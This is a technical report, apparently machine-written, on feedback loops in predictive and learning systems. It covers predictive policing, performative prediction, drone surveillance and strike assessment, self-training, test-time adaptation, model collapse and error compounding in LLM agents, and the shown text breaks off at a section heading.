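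In the loop model, the gain here is exactly 1. On average, the next sighting does not change each road's share of the records, so an early lead neither grows nor fades, while the number of records that seem to support it keeps rising. Starting with more records helps only if they are balanced between the roads. If each road starts with ten, the long-run share typically lands within about 11 percentage points of an even split. If one road starts with eight and the other with two, the first road's long-run share averages 80%, even though the roads are identical.

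When the true rates differ, the gain rises above 1. Ensign and colleagues prove that if area A has a crime rate of 10% and area B a rate of 11%, the urn eventually sends every patrol to B. This is true in the limit, which can take extremely long to approach. If we ignore chance, an urn that starts with one record for each area needs more than 30 billion records before nine tenths of them are from B, so early luck matters far more than runaway growth when the areas are nearly equal. If one area has twice the crime of the other, about 90 records are enough.

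Reports from residents weaken the loop, because they arrive whether or not a patrol is present. Of two districts in Oakland, California, the busier one had 56.7% of the crime, but the urn model sent every patrol there when it used only police discoveries. When residents' reports have the same weight as police discoveries, the paper's formula sends about 60% of patrols there. This assumes that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere. Few people make such reports on a battlefield, and some of those who do may work for the enemy.

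### Discounting the system's own attention

Ensign and colleagues correct the urn model with one extra draw. After an officer finds a crime, the software draws a second ball and adds the new record only if the two balls differ in colour. The software therefore discards 90% of the new records from an area that receives 90% of the visits, and 10% of those from the other area.

Suppose the drone makes 90 flights over road A and 10 over road B, and each road produces a suspicious sighting on one flight in five. The database receives 18 sightings from A and 2 from B. The correction keeps a tenth of the first and nine tenths of the second, or 1.8 from each on average. The roads now correctly look equal, but the software has discarded more than 80% of its data. Survey statisticians instead keep every record and divide it by the probability of collecting it. This gives 18/0.9 = 20 for A and 2/0.1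 = 20 for B, but a single chance sighting on road B then counts as ten.

The correction is applied to the data before they enter the predictive software, so a police force could use it without access to the software's code. In a simulated year with PredPol, a commercial system that forecasts where crime will occur, the uncorrected predictions varied widely between runs. The corrected predictions fluctuated around the true split but were still noisy.

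To apply the correction, the operator must know how likely the system was to visit each place, and which records came from its own patrols rather than from outside. Every place must also have had some chance of a visit. Many systems send patrols only to the highest-scoring areas, which leaves the rest with no chance, and no weighting can recover records that nobody collected. Finally, what the patrols report must be accurate. If the image classifier mistakes flour trucks for hostile vehicles, the correction recovers the true rate of alarms, which is still a false measure of hostile traffic. Ensign and colleagues concede that their solution may fail once discoveries no longer reflect true crime rates.

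### Oakland, Baltimore and the missing field trial

The Oakland figures come from an earlier simulation that brought the problem to wide attention, in *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016). To measure drug crime independently of the police, Lum and Isaac combined a national health survey with a synthetic population that matched Oakland's demographics, and estimated how many drug users lived in each square of a map. Drug use appeared fairly even across the city, but in 2010 two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times more drug arrests than the areas outside them.

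Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records to see which squares it would have flagged on each day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar between the two groups. This test had no feedback, so it showed only that the algorithm reproduced a bias in its input. In a second test, they added 20% to the crimes recorded in each flagged square and fed the larger numbers back into the algorithm. The gap between its predictions for flagged and unflagged squares grew wider than in the first test.

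The 20% was an assumption, and as The Markup (2021) noted, the study did not use predictions that any police force had received. Critics also objected that people often take drugs away from home. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, a co-author of the study replies that the second test does not depend on where drug users live, and that even representative data would become unrepresentative once extra patrols found extra crime. This reply supports the mechanism but gives no reason to expect an effect of any particular size.

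*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) used Baltimore crime records to compare PredPol with traditional hot-spot policing, which sends officers wherever recorded crime is densest. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting a given crime, so two officers caught 75%, while in a neighbourhood with no officers only the crimes residents reported were recorded. Over 300 simulated days, both approaches concentrated patrols. PredPol was fairer and more accurate on average, but Semsar and colleagues conclude that it amplified bias faster and might do worse over a longer period. When measured by the racial gap in police numbers, however, a hot-spot method using one month of records drifted fastest in most settings. In some settings, the drift was towards too many officers in white neighbourhoods.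 Simple methods can therefore produce this feedback too, and the direction of the bias depends on the local records.

Semsar and colleagues also discuss a randomised trial from 2018 in which human analysts chose the patrol areas on some days and an algorithm chose them on others. The trial found no significant racial difference in arrests between the two sets of days, but it did not follow what happens as an algorithm learns from the patrols it has directed.

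### When retraining settles

An urn describes a system that changes its records. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, created a framework that also covers systems that change the world. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Each model θ, once in use, gives rise to its own distribution of data, D(θ). The usual response to changing data is to retrain, which means choosing the next model to minimise the expected loss (the penalty for wrong predictions) on the data that the last model produced:

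θ(t+1) = the model with the smallest expected loss on D(θ(t))

Whether this process settles depends on how strongly predictions move the data. Perdomo and colleagues measure that strength by ε. If two models differ by a distance d, the data they produce differ by at most ε·d. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

where γ is the minimum curvature of the loss around its lowest point, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the model or the data change. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so this ratio is an upper limit on the loop gain. If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. An enemy who always takes the road that the model rates as safe would keep the drone switching between roads forever.

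A stable model is one that retraining returns unchanged, which is no guarantee that it is right. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, and the same mathematics fits the two roads. Suppose 60% of drivers on road A and 40% on road B would turn off at the sight of a drone if the software's scores had no effect. A higher score brings more patrols, which make drivers more nervous. The chance that a driver on road A turns off is then 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.3θ, while the model predicts 0.5 + θ. On road B the signs are reversed. Each retraining gives

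θ(t+1) = 0.1 + 0.3·θ(t)

This is the loop model from the start of the report, with g = 0.3 and b = 0.1, so θ settles at 0.1/(1 − 0.3), or about 0.143.

| Model | Prediction for road A | Actual rate once in use | Mean squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained before deployment | 60% | 63% | 0.234 |
| Stable after retraining | 64.3% | 64.3% | 0.230 |
| Lowest possible error | 75% | 67.5% | 0.225 |

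The stable model correctly predicts the behavior of drivers made nervous by the patrols it prompts, but not how they would behave without those patrols. The 64.3% figure for road A therefore partly reflects the effect of the software. The model in the last row has the smallest error even though it overstates the rate, because the overstatement brings more patrols, which make the drivers more predictable. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable and lowest-error models are close together when ε is small and the loss is well behaved, but neither stability nor low error protects the drivers.

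Selective observation produces an even worse stable point. If an urn model sends every flight to road B, all its new records come from B. Retraining on them provides no information about A, so the model keeps sending every flight to B.

### Extensions and field evidence since 2025

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys later work. In one extension, the data depend on their own previous state as well as on the current model, which suits cases where people adapt gradually. An armed group that changes its routes over several weeks would fit this version better than the original. Another extension covers cases where a prediction changes only the outcome for the person concerned, as when a school gives extra help to a pupil whom software rates as likely to drop out.

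Other research looks for ways to detect or limit the effect. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes detecting it by intervention, and cites earlier work in which false positives increased after a model trained on cases it had already made predictions about. *Performative Risk Control* (2025) adjusts a model's decision threshold in small steps without changing the model itself. This kept the risk within limits in a credit-scoring example where applicants tried to manipulate their scores, although the method sometimes finds nothing better than its preset safe threshold. In *Performative Learning Theory* (2026), Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues prove limits on how well a model can generalise when people react to it. In their worst case, the people in the sample make the predictions come true while the wider population does the opposite. They conclude that the more a system changes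 the world, the less it can learn from it.

Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has deployed a series of models in the real world and recorded the data each one produced. Such a study would cover only the models it tried, and could be expensive or unethical. Without one, it is hard to tell whether a working system satisfies ε < γ/β. *Performative Power* (2022) uses a narrower measurement from search advertising, where moving an advertisement from the second slot to the first raised its clicks by about 21%. Software that treats clicks as a measure of interest is therefore partly measuring the effect of its own ranking.

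### Surveillance and strike assessment

Surveillance adds to the files of people who are already under suspicion. Suppose an innocent man does something that looks suspicious, such as meeting a stranger at a roadside, in 5% of the hours he spends outdoors. The chance of observing at least one such event is 5% in one hour and 87% in 40 hours. If the software stores the event but not the number of hours observed, the man it chose to watch will look more dangerous than his equally innocent neighbour.

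Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive made with the AI Now Institute, illustrates the sequence with a fictional story. Software flags unusual trucks at a disused community centre, so the army tracks every phone that enters the building. One visitor's phone leads to a search of his contacts, posts and movements, and he gets a risk score of seven out of ten. Visitors to other buildings are not scrutinised in the same way. The story does not show how often this happens, but real data have similar gaps. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that sensor availability can skew the data used for military decision support.

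After a strike, the rules for classifying the dead affect what a system can learn from it. The New York Times reported in 2012, citing officials, that the Obama administration in effect counted all military-age men in a strike zone as combatants unless explicit intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. In 2016 the US Director of National Intelligence denied that the government treated every military-age man near a target as a combatant. Under the rule the newspaper described, missing evidence counts as confirmation that a man was a combatant. If ten strikes each kill one military-age man and four of the dead are civilians whom nobody investigates, the records show ten successes. Software later trained on these records treats the four civilians as verified examples of combatants.

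Physical damage is easier to confirm than identity. After a missile hits the flour truck, images show a burnt vehicle and the driver's phone goes silent. Both would be just as likely if he had been carrying rockets, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds that the truck was hostile should not change. A large secondary explosion would be better evidence of rockets, although flour dust can explode too. A fall in attacks over the following week is also ambiguous, because commanders often strike after an unusually bad week and the next week would probably have been quieter anyway. Assessing a strike from such signs, or from the intelligence file used to select the target, means inferring success instead of observing it, as Annett and Giordano warn.

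### Random checks and what they cost

Random checks send some flights to places the model did not choose. They give every place a known chance of being visited, which the urn correction requires, and their results are informative even when the model is wrong.

Assigning some flights at random takes scarce sensors away from known threats, but the loss can be small. Suppose an army has 100 flights a week, and its model predicts that 30% of flights over road A will find something, against 10% over road B. The army assigns ten flights to the roads at random, so about five go to B, and sends the rest to A. If the model is right, the army loses one sighting a week out of 30. If the model has the roads the wrong way round, sending every flight to A loses 20 sightings a week until someone notices. With five flights a week over B, the difference between the roads' sighting rates takes about ten weeks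 to reach three standard errors.

This calculation counts all sightings as equal, which a commander whose unit is under fire won't accept. But the operator doesn't have to take the checks out of emergency flights or spread them evenly. A place can have a 2% chance of a visit, as long as the operator records that probability and never lets it fall to zero. Unpredictable flights also make it harder for an opponent to exploit the patrol pattern. The objection is strongest for rare events. If one flight in 1,000 would find something, five flights a week will reveal almost nothing before the front line moves.

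An army cannot fire missiles at random to test whether a model chooses targets well, but it can fully investigate a random sample of past strikes, with site visits and interviews where possible. It can also follow up targets that the software flagged but commanders did not strike. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests that hospitals could similarly learn from patients who received treatment despite a poor prognosis. It also proposes giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, though this would shrink the pool of data. The spared targets and treated patients are rarely typical, however, since a commander who holds fire, for example, usually has a reason.

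A separate assessment team helps if it has separate evidence. A team that reads the original target file inherits the file's errors, even if its chain of command is independent. The team should record what it sees in the post-strike images before it learns what the target was supposed to be, and it needs at least one source that wasn't used to select the target. Neither the urn model nor the policing simulations test such teams, so the case for them rests on the general value of independent evidence.

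The easiest remedy is to record what the system did not observe. For each area and period, the log should show which sensor covered it, for how many hours, and how likely the system was to send that sensor there. The record would then show that the man watched for 40 hours had one suspicious event in that time, which is fewer than an innocent man would average. An unwatched road would appear in the database as unknown instead of clear. A log cannot supply the missing observations, but it is needed to calculate the urn correction afterwards and to tell where a random check would be most useful.

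## Retraining and adapting on a system's own outputs

A false label does more lasting damage once it becomes training data. Deleting the flour truck's entry corrects the database, but a classifier that has learned from the entry will keep labelling similar trucks as hostile. Engineers still let models learn from their own outputs, because images are plentiful and correct labels are expensive. This can work very well if the model also gets enough correct information from other sources.

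### Self-training and the confidence threshold

Self-training means updating a model on labels the model itself produced, known as pseudo-labels. A typical version has four steps.

1. **Start.** Engineers train the model on a small set of images that people have labelled.
2. **Predict.** The model labels a much larger set of unlabelled images.
3. **Filter.** The software keeps predictions above a confidence threshold, say 90%, and treats them as correct.
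4. **Update.** The model trains on both sets, and the process returns to step 2.

The threshold removes images that the model classifies with low confidence, but not mistakes that it makes with high confidence. If covered loads appeared only on hostile trucks in the first training set, the classifier might score a flour truck under a tarpaulin as 95% hostile. That label would pass the filter, and training on it would push the scores of that truck and similar ones towards 100%. The filter would also drop a blurred picture of a real rocket launcher that scored only 60%. Self-training the overconfident Air Force recogniser on 1,000 of its detections, with a threshold of 80%, would have added about 750 false labels to the training set, because only about a quarter of its detections were right.

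In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) measured the damage done by confirmation bias, in which a network fits its own wrong labels, becomes more confident in them and then resists correction. They also tested ways to limit it. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with 500 labelled images and about 44,500 unlabelled ones. Their basic version used the network's full set of probabilities for each image as that image's label, instead of using a threshold. It misclassified 52.44% of the validation images, and its certainty about wrong answers rose sharply during training.

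Mixup, which discourages extreme confidence by training the network on blends of two images and their labels, reduced the error to 32.10%. Putting at least 16 human-labelled images in every batch of 100, instead of about one, reduced it further, to 13.68%. These images came from the same set of 500, so the network was corrected more often without receiving any new information.

With further refinements, self-training reduced the error on a separate test set to 8.80%, compared with 37.60% for a network that learned from the 500 labelled images alone. But with the same combination of mixup and 16 labelled images, a different network design had an error of 29.50% until Arazo and colleagues added other safeguards. They also studied only categories of equal size, whereas hostile vehicles are usually a small minority of the traffic.

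### How many labels must come from outside

A toy model shows why the share of self-made labels matters so much. Let a be that share, and let e0 be the error of a model that learns only from independent labels. Let g be the factor by which errors grow when a model learns from its predecessor's labels. Then

e(t+1) = (1−a)·e0 + a·g·e(t)

The gain of the whole loop is a·g. When it is below 1, the error settles at (1−a)·e0/(1−a·g). In the table, the error starts at 5%, with e0 = 5% and g = 1.1.

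| Self-made share a | Error after 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | Long run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 5.6% | 5.6% | settles at 5.6% |
| 0.8 | 7.4% | 8.3% | settles at 8.3% |
| 0.9 | 9.3% | 22.8% | settles at 50% |
| 0.95 | 10.8% | 89.8% | grows to saturation |

The tipping point is a = 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Just below it, the error levels off, but with half of the outputs wrong. With a = 0.95, the error keeps growing until it reaches 100% after 53 rounds. After ten rounds, however, the last two rows differ by only 1.5 percentage points, so a short test would hardly distinguish a stable system from a failing one.

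If g is 0.9 instead, a system with 95% self-made labels settles at 1.7%, which is better than independent labels alone would achieve. This can happen when the wrong labels are scattered and the network learns the general pattern instead of each mistake. Systematic mistakes, such as labelling every covered truck hostile, form a pattern, so the network learns them. These values of g are invented, and in a real system g would change from round to round.

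### Adapting during use without labels

Some systems keep learning after deployment, which is called test-time adaptation. A driverless car that leaves a tunnel or enters fog encounters images unlike those it was trained on and has no one to label them. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey, lists the usual constraints: no labels, no access to the original training data and often only a few updates per batch. Under these constraints, a is 1 in the toy model, and nothing external limits the error.

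Many of these methods build on Tent, which minimises entropy. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability across the possible classes:

H = −Σ p·log(p)

After each batch, Tent adjusts scale and shift settings inside the network to lower the entropy of its predictions. A prediction of 60% truck and 40% bus has an entropy of 0.67, and one of 99% and 1% has an entropy of 0.06. The adjustment makes the model more confident in correct answers if its leading guess is usually right, but it strengthens the mistake if the guess is wrong, and the altered model then labels the next batch. The formula also has no penalty for assigning every image to one class with complete certainty, which gives the lowest possible entropy, zero.

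Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, tested Tent on photographs in 100 categories, with 15 kinds of image corruption applied in turn, including noise, blur, snow and fog. On the first kind, Tent classified 62.8% of the photographs correctly, compared with 27.0% for the same network without adaptation. By the fifteenth, Tent's accuracy had fallen to 9.6%, while the unadapted network scored 58.8%.

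*Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2023) analyses this kind of collapse in a classifier simple enough to study mathematically. The classifier sorts numbers into two overlapping groups, centred on 0 and 2, and updates its estimate of each group from its own labels. The simulation flipped 10% of its correct labels for the second group at every step. The mislabelled numbers pulled the first group's average towards the second group, which caused more mislabelling, until the classifier put every number in one group. An image-recognition network failed in a similar way, labelling almost every animal as a deer and vehicles as aeroplanes. Categories that already looked alike to the original network merged most easily, which suggests that a drone's classifier would confuse civilian and military lorries long before it confused lorries with cattle.

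### What resets and anchors achieved

Wang and colleagues' method, CoTTA, keeps two copies of the network, a student and a teacher. The student learns from each batch using labels from the teacher, whose weights are a slow moving average of the student's. When the original network has low confidence in its prediction for an image, the teacher averages its own predictions over 32 altered versions of that image. After every update, CoTTA also returns a random 1% of the student's weights to their original values. On CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption, accuracy rose from 56.5% without adaptation to 83.8%. Most of this gain did not require learning, since accuracy reached 79.6% just from recalculating the network's normalisation statistics, the averages it uses to rescale its internal signals, for each batch.

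That test passed through the corruptions only once. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) built a longer one, Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), in which each run has 7.5 million images and one corruption gradually fades into another. All but one of the existing methods they tested eventually collapsed, which they define as becoming less accurate than the unadapted network. Their own method, RDumb, beat all the others. It adapts by minimising entropy and returns to the original weights every 1,000 batches.

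*When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) later tested newer methods on the same benchmark. The table shows average accuracy for one standard network. The first six rows are from Press and colleagues, and the last three are from Lim and colleagues.

| Method | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No adaptation | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
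| Normalisation statistics only | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| ETA (ignores uncertain predictions) | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| CoTTA | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| RDumb | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |
| PeTTA | 36.9% | 22.6% | 6.0% |
| ROID with RDumb's resets | 49.7% | 40.1% | 15.4% |
| ROID with adaptive partial resets | 51.4% | 42.8% | 22.2% |

ETA's results show that confidence thresholds can fail in practice. ETA learns only from low-entropy predictions and skips those too similar to what it has recently seen. On an older, shorter benchmark it scored 43.8%, compared with 18.0% for the unadapted network, but on CCC-Medium it scored only 1.1%.

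PeTTA, from Hoang and colleagues, addresses recurring conditions, such as the daily cycle of light in front of a surveillance camera. It measures how far the network's internal representation of each class has moved from the original. As the distance grows, PeTTA pulls the weights more strongly towards their original values and learns more slowly. Over 20 passes through the corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the accuracy of an earlier method, RoTTA, fell from 75.4% to 29.7%, dropping below that of the unadapted network on the seventh pass. PeTTA's accuracy rose from 75.7% to 77.0%. A third method, TRIBE, did better than PeTTA on this test but collapsed to 0.1% on a harder set of images. PeTTA needs statistics from the original training data, and Hoang and colleagues concede that it cannot guarantee that errors will stop building up.

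They also reported PeTTA ahead of RDumb on CCC, with about 36% accuracy against 25%. Two teams that reran the methods in 2026 found RDumb ahead. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) reports 37.0% for RDumb and 13.4% for PeTTA, below the 16.8% of the unadapted network. Differences in set-up may explain part of this disagreement, but an operator should not rely on a ranking from one laboratory.

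### Recent results on long and recurring shifts

Resetting a model on a fixed schedule discards useful learning along with the errors, and the resets may come too early or too late. Lim and colleagues instead track how heavily the model's predictions concentrate on a few classes. When the concentration rises above its running average, their method resets the layers nearest the output, and the larger the excess, the more layers it resets. They added this to ROID, a method that continually blends the adapted weights with the original ones. On a recurring set of four severe corruptions, accuracy rose from 35.7% on the first pass to 43.0% on the twentieth. With RDumb's fixed schedule, it rose only from 35.6% to 35.8%.

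The trigger responds to the pattern of predictions, whether or not they are right. A convoy of similar vehicles could set it off, although Lim and colleagues found that unnecessary resets did little harm and sometimes helped. It could also miss an error that leaves the class totals balanced, such as when the model swaps flour trucks and rocket carriers in equal numbers. Choosing settings is also difficult, because a unit that enters an unfamiliar environment without labels has nothing to tune them on. Lim and colleagues chose theirs on a small sample from CCC-Hard, and *Test-Time Distillation for Continual Model Adaptation* (2025) had to set CoTTA's confidence threshold from 0.1 to 0.62 depending on the dataset.

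Sójka and colleagues found a simpler weakness in the averaged teacher that CoTTA and several other methods use. Its weights follow

teacher(n) = β·teacher(n−1) + (1−β)·student(n)

where β is usually 0.999. The original network's direct contribution after n updates is therefore 0.999ⁿ, which is 37% after 1,000 updates and less than 1% after 5,000. By then the teacher consists almost entirely of past students, including their mistakes. The averaging delays the loop but does not break it.

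Sójka and colleagues propose setting β to 1, so the teacher never changes. The student still learns, because it and the teacher see different versions of each image. They tested this on four methods, five long benchmarks and two batch sizes. The usual teachers ended at least one percentage point below the unadapted network in 21 of the 40 cases, while the fixed teachers did so in three.

This stability can reduce accuracy. On 20 passes through a corrupted version of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the fixed teacher lowered CoTTA's accuracy from 52.8% to 35.4%, though that was still nearly twice the unadapted network's 18.0%. As in the toy model, which option looked safe depended on the length of the test. A very slowly changing teacher, with β at 0.9999, also did better than the fixed one over 20 passes but ended far behind it over 100.

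### Generative models trained on generated data

Models that generate text or images can enter the same loop. An army with few photographs of an enemy missile might generate thousands more, then train its next image generator partly on those. The best-known warning about this is a 2024 *Nature* paper by Shumailov and colleagues. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites it among the studies showing that such training can erode a distribution's tails (its rare cases) and reduce its diversity.

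Rare cases can disappear by chance alone. If one image in 100 shows an unusual launcher and each generation trains on 100 images, a given training set has a 37% chance of containing no images of it. A generator trained without the launcher will not produce it, so the launcher will also be missing from its successors' training data. Larger training sets delay the loss and shift it to rarer cases.

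Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that most such experiments discard the old data after each generation, whereas in practice generated data accumulate alongside real data. They trained a series of small language models on children's stories. When each model's output replaced the previous training set, the test error rose from one generation to the next. When they added the output to the existing data, the error stayed level or fell. Larger training sets do not explain the difference, because the error still rose, though more slowly, when they replaced the old data with a growing amount of synthetic text. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories, so the result concerns keeping the starting data, whatever their origin.

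They also proved a limit for linear models, the simplest kind. The table takes the error from fitting the first model as one unit.

| Generations | New data replace old | Synthetic data only, in growing amounts | Old data kept, new data added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | at most 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | at most 1.63 |
| Long run | no limit | no limit | at most 1.64 |

When data accumulate, the batch from generation i makes up only 1/i of the training set, so its random error adds about 1/i² to the squared error. These additions sum to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, which never exceeds 1.65 however many generations are trained.

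A model can still lose quality when its error is limited. In an image model trained on faces, the error kept rising slowly even with accumulation, and details such as glasses faded from the generated pictures. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on accumulated synthetic data ends up worse than one trained purely on real data.

The continuing dispute is partly about how to define collapse. In their proof, Gerstgrasser and colleagues count only an error that grows without limit. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses the term whenever a model does significantly worse than it would have done with the same amount of natural data. The linear case can meet the second definition without meeting the first. After ten generations, accumulation gives an error of up to 1.55 units, while ten times as much real data would give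 about 0.1.

The remaining disagreement is about how much real data is enough. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a small share as seriously damaging in some settings and harmless, or even helpful, in others. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) shows a diffusion model that remains stable when 90% of each round's data are fresh and real. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) cites a new paper, *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, on the much simpler task of repeatedly estimating a bell curve.

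According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, the outcome depends on the quality of the first model, the share of real data that remains and how the training set grows. The paper adds that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions. Real military data also has to be correctly labelled. A genuine photograph of the flour truck labelled "hostile" is a false training example, and keeping the original archive preserves that error.

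### Choosing between the remedies

| Remedy | Effect on the loop | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resets | Erase what the model has learned since deployment, including its errors | Lose useful learning and restore the original model's errors |
| Anchoring to the original model | Limits how far errors can carry the model | Slows adaptation to large changes |
| Retained verified data | Supply correct examples in every update | Describe past conditions |
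| New human labels | Bring in current independent evidence | Cost time and may themselves be wrong |
| Freezing in the field | Stops the model learning from its own outputs | Accuracy falls as conditions change |

Resets and anchoring both rely on the original model being correct, so they suit errors that arise after deployment. If the first training set already contained the false link between tarpaulins and rockets, every reset restores that link.

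Retained data have the same limitation when the enemy introduces something new, but they are easy to reuse, and Arazo and colleagues show that a few hundred correct labels can guide training on a much larger unlabelled set. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes collapse mainly to the gradual loss of information about the real data, and cites work in which regularly adding new real data prevented it. An army that retrains its models therefore needs a steady supply of new verified examples as well as an archive.

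New labels help most if people also check images the model is confident about. To save effort, people are often sent only the uncertain cases, which would leave the flour truck, at 95% confidence, unchecked. A random sample includes confident cases too. If the true error rate is 10%, checking 300 random images estimates it with a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points. The sample still covers only places the system selected, and the labels are independent evidence only if the person checking did not copy the model's answer.

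### What freezing costs when the enemy changes tactics

A frozen model cannot get worse by training on its own outputs, but the system around it can still consolidate an error. For example, a language-model agent may write a false label into its notes and read it back.

When Press and colleagues ran 15 severe corruptions one after another, the frozen network was 18.0% accurate and RDumb 46.5%. Recalculating the normalisation statistics for each batch gave 31.5%, nearly half of RDumb's improvement, without carrying any learned error from one batch to the next. This is a good compromise for some networks. But in a road-scene test by Wang and colleagues, where the network had only one layer that the method applied to, recalculating the statistics lowered the score from 56.7 to 52.0 out of 100.

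A stronger model can also reduce the need to adapt. In tests by Lim and colleagues, a newer type of network scored 54.9% on CCC-Easy without adaptation, while the best adapted version of the older network scored 51.5%. On CCC-Hard, the best adapted version of the older network still scored higher than the newer one, 22.2% to 14.8%.

None of these tests includes an opponent. Hoang and colleagues explicitly assume that the images may change but the correct label for any given image does not. Noise and fog fit this assumption because they change only how a truck looks. Camouflage or smoke may roughly fit it too, so adaptation could help against them. An enemy who starts moving rockets in flour trucks violates it, because the same picture now needs a different label.

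Suppose a frozen classifier finds eight of the ten hostile vehicles that pass each day. The enemy then moves half of its rockets to flour trucks, which the classifier always labels harmless, so it finds only four a day. If a corrected version takes 30 days to arrive, the army misses 120 vehicles it would have found before, compared with 28 if it takes a week. Test-time adaptation would not help find them, since the model would label the new trucks harmless and then train on that label. An enemy who knew the model was learning could also send harmless decoys past it to shape what it learned.

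When tactics change, then, the main harm comes from slow labelling and slow updates. This favours freezing the model in the field and retraining it elsewhere on a mixture of archived and newly verified examples, with each version tested and approved before release. The unit also needs to know when its model has become outdated. Lim and colleagues calculate how often the adapted and original networks disagree, and adjust how the model learns accordingly. A unit could run an adapting copy beside the frozen model, without using the copy to make decisions, and send images for human labelling when the two models' outputs begin to diverge. This could reveal a change in appearance, but both models would probably still classify the flour trucks as harmless.

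## Language-model agents that reuse their own earlier outputs

A language model can reinforce its own errors without retraining, because its earlier outputs become part of its input. Large language models (LLMs) write by repeatedly predicting what comes next in their context, which is the text supplied to them plus whatever they have written so far. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions, each informed by the results of the earlier ones. In an LLM agent, the model chooses an action such as a database search, other software carries it out, and both the action and its result are added to the context for the next choice. Many agents also save notes for later tasks. If an agent that plans drone flights wrongly notes that the flour truck is hostile, it may base every later plan on that note.

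### Errors over a long chain of actions

Suppose every step of a task succeeds with the same probability p, regardless of the other steps, and a single error ruins the result. The chance of completing all t steps is then pᵗ. At 99% accuracy per step, a 100-step task succeeds about 37% of the time.

| Accuracy per step | 100 steps succeed | 1,000 steps succeed | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
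| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.003% | practically never | 7 |
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

Cutting the error rate tenfold lets an agent complete tasks about ten times longer. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this relationship to argue that small gains on short tests can hide large gains on long ones. The same relationship means that an agent can look reliable in a ten-step trial but fail on most 100-step missions.

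Real errors are seldom independent. An agent that opens the wrong file will probably read the wrong figures and then draw the wrong conclusion. The problem is worse for agents trained on recordings of an expert, a method called imitation learning. The expert rarely made mistakes, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover from one. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of making its first mistake at each step, and gets every step after that mistake wrong. It makes about 0.5 errors on average over ten steps and about 37 over 100 steps, so a task ten times as long produces about 70 times as many errors. If errors were independent, the averages would be 0.1 and 1.

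In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved that if an agent imitating an expert errs with probability ε in the situations the expert encountered, and each bad step adds a penalty of at most 1, the agent's total penalty over T steps exceeds the expert's by at most εT². The limit grows with T² because a mistake can happen at any of T steps and can spoil up to T steps.

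A year later, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published DAgger, a training method that reduces this growth. The agent acts, the expert gives the right action for each situation the agent reached, and the agent trains on those corrections before acting again. The limit on the extra cost then becomes roughly uεT, where ε is the error rate in situations the agent itself reaches and u is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If mistakes are easy to repair, u is small and the limit grows in proportion to T. If an agent has fired a missile at the flour truck, no expert can repair the mistake, and u can be as large as T, so the limit can again grow in proportion to T².

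DAgger needs an expert who is available throughout training, but *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that recordings of the expert can sometimes be enough. The paper studied the standard LLM training loss, which penalises a model more when it gives less probability to the expert's action. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and the model can represent that behaviour with one set of rules for all steps, the reward lost relative to the expert no longer grows quadratically with T. It grows in proportion to T when each step has its own reward, and need not grow with T at all when the total reward has a fixed limit, as in a task that simply succeeds or fails. The proof compares whole sequences of actions instead of single steps, but it assumes that the agent works in the environment where the expert made the recordings, which is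 unlikely when an opponent keeps changing that environment.

### When past mistakes raise the error rate

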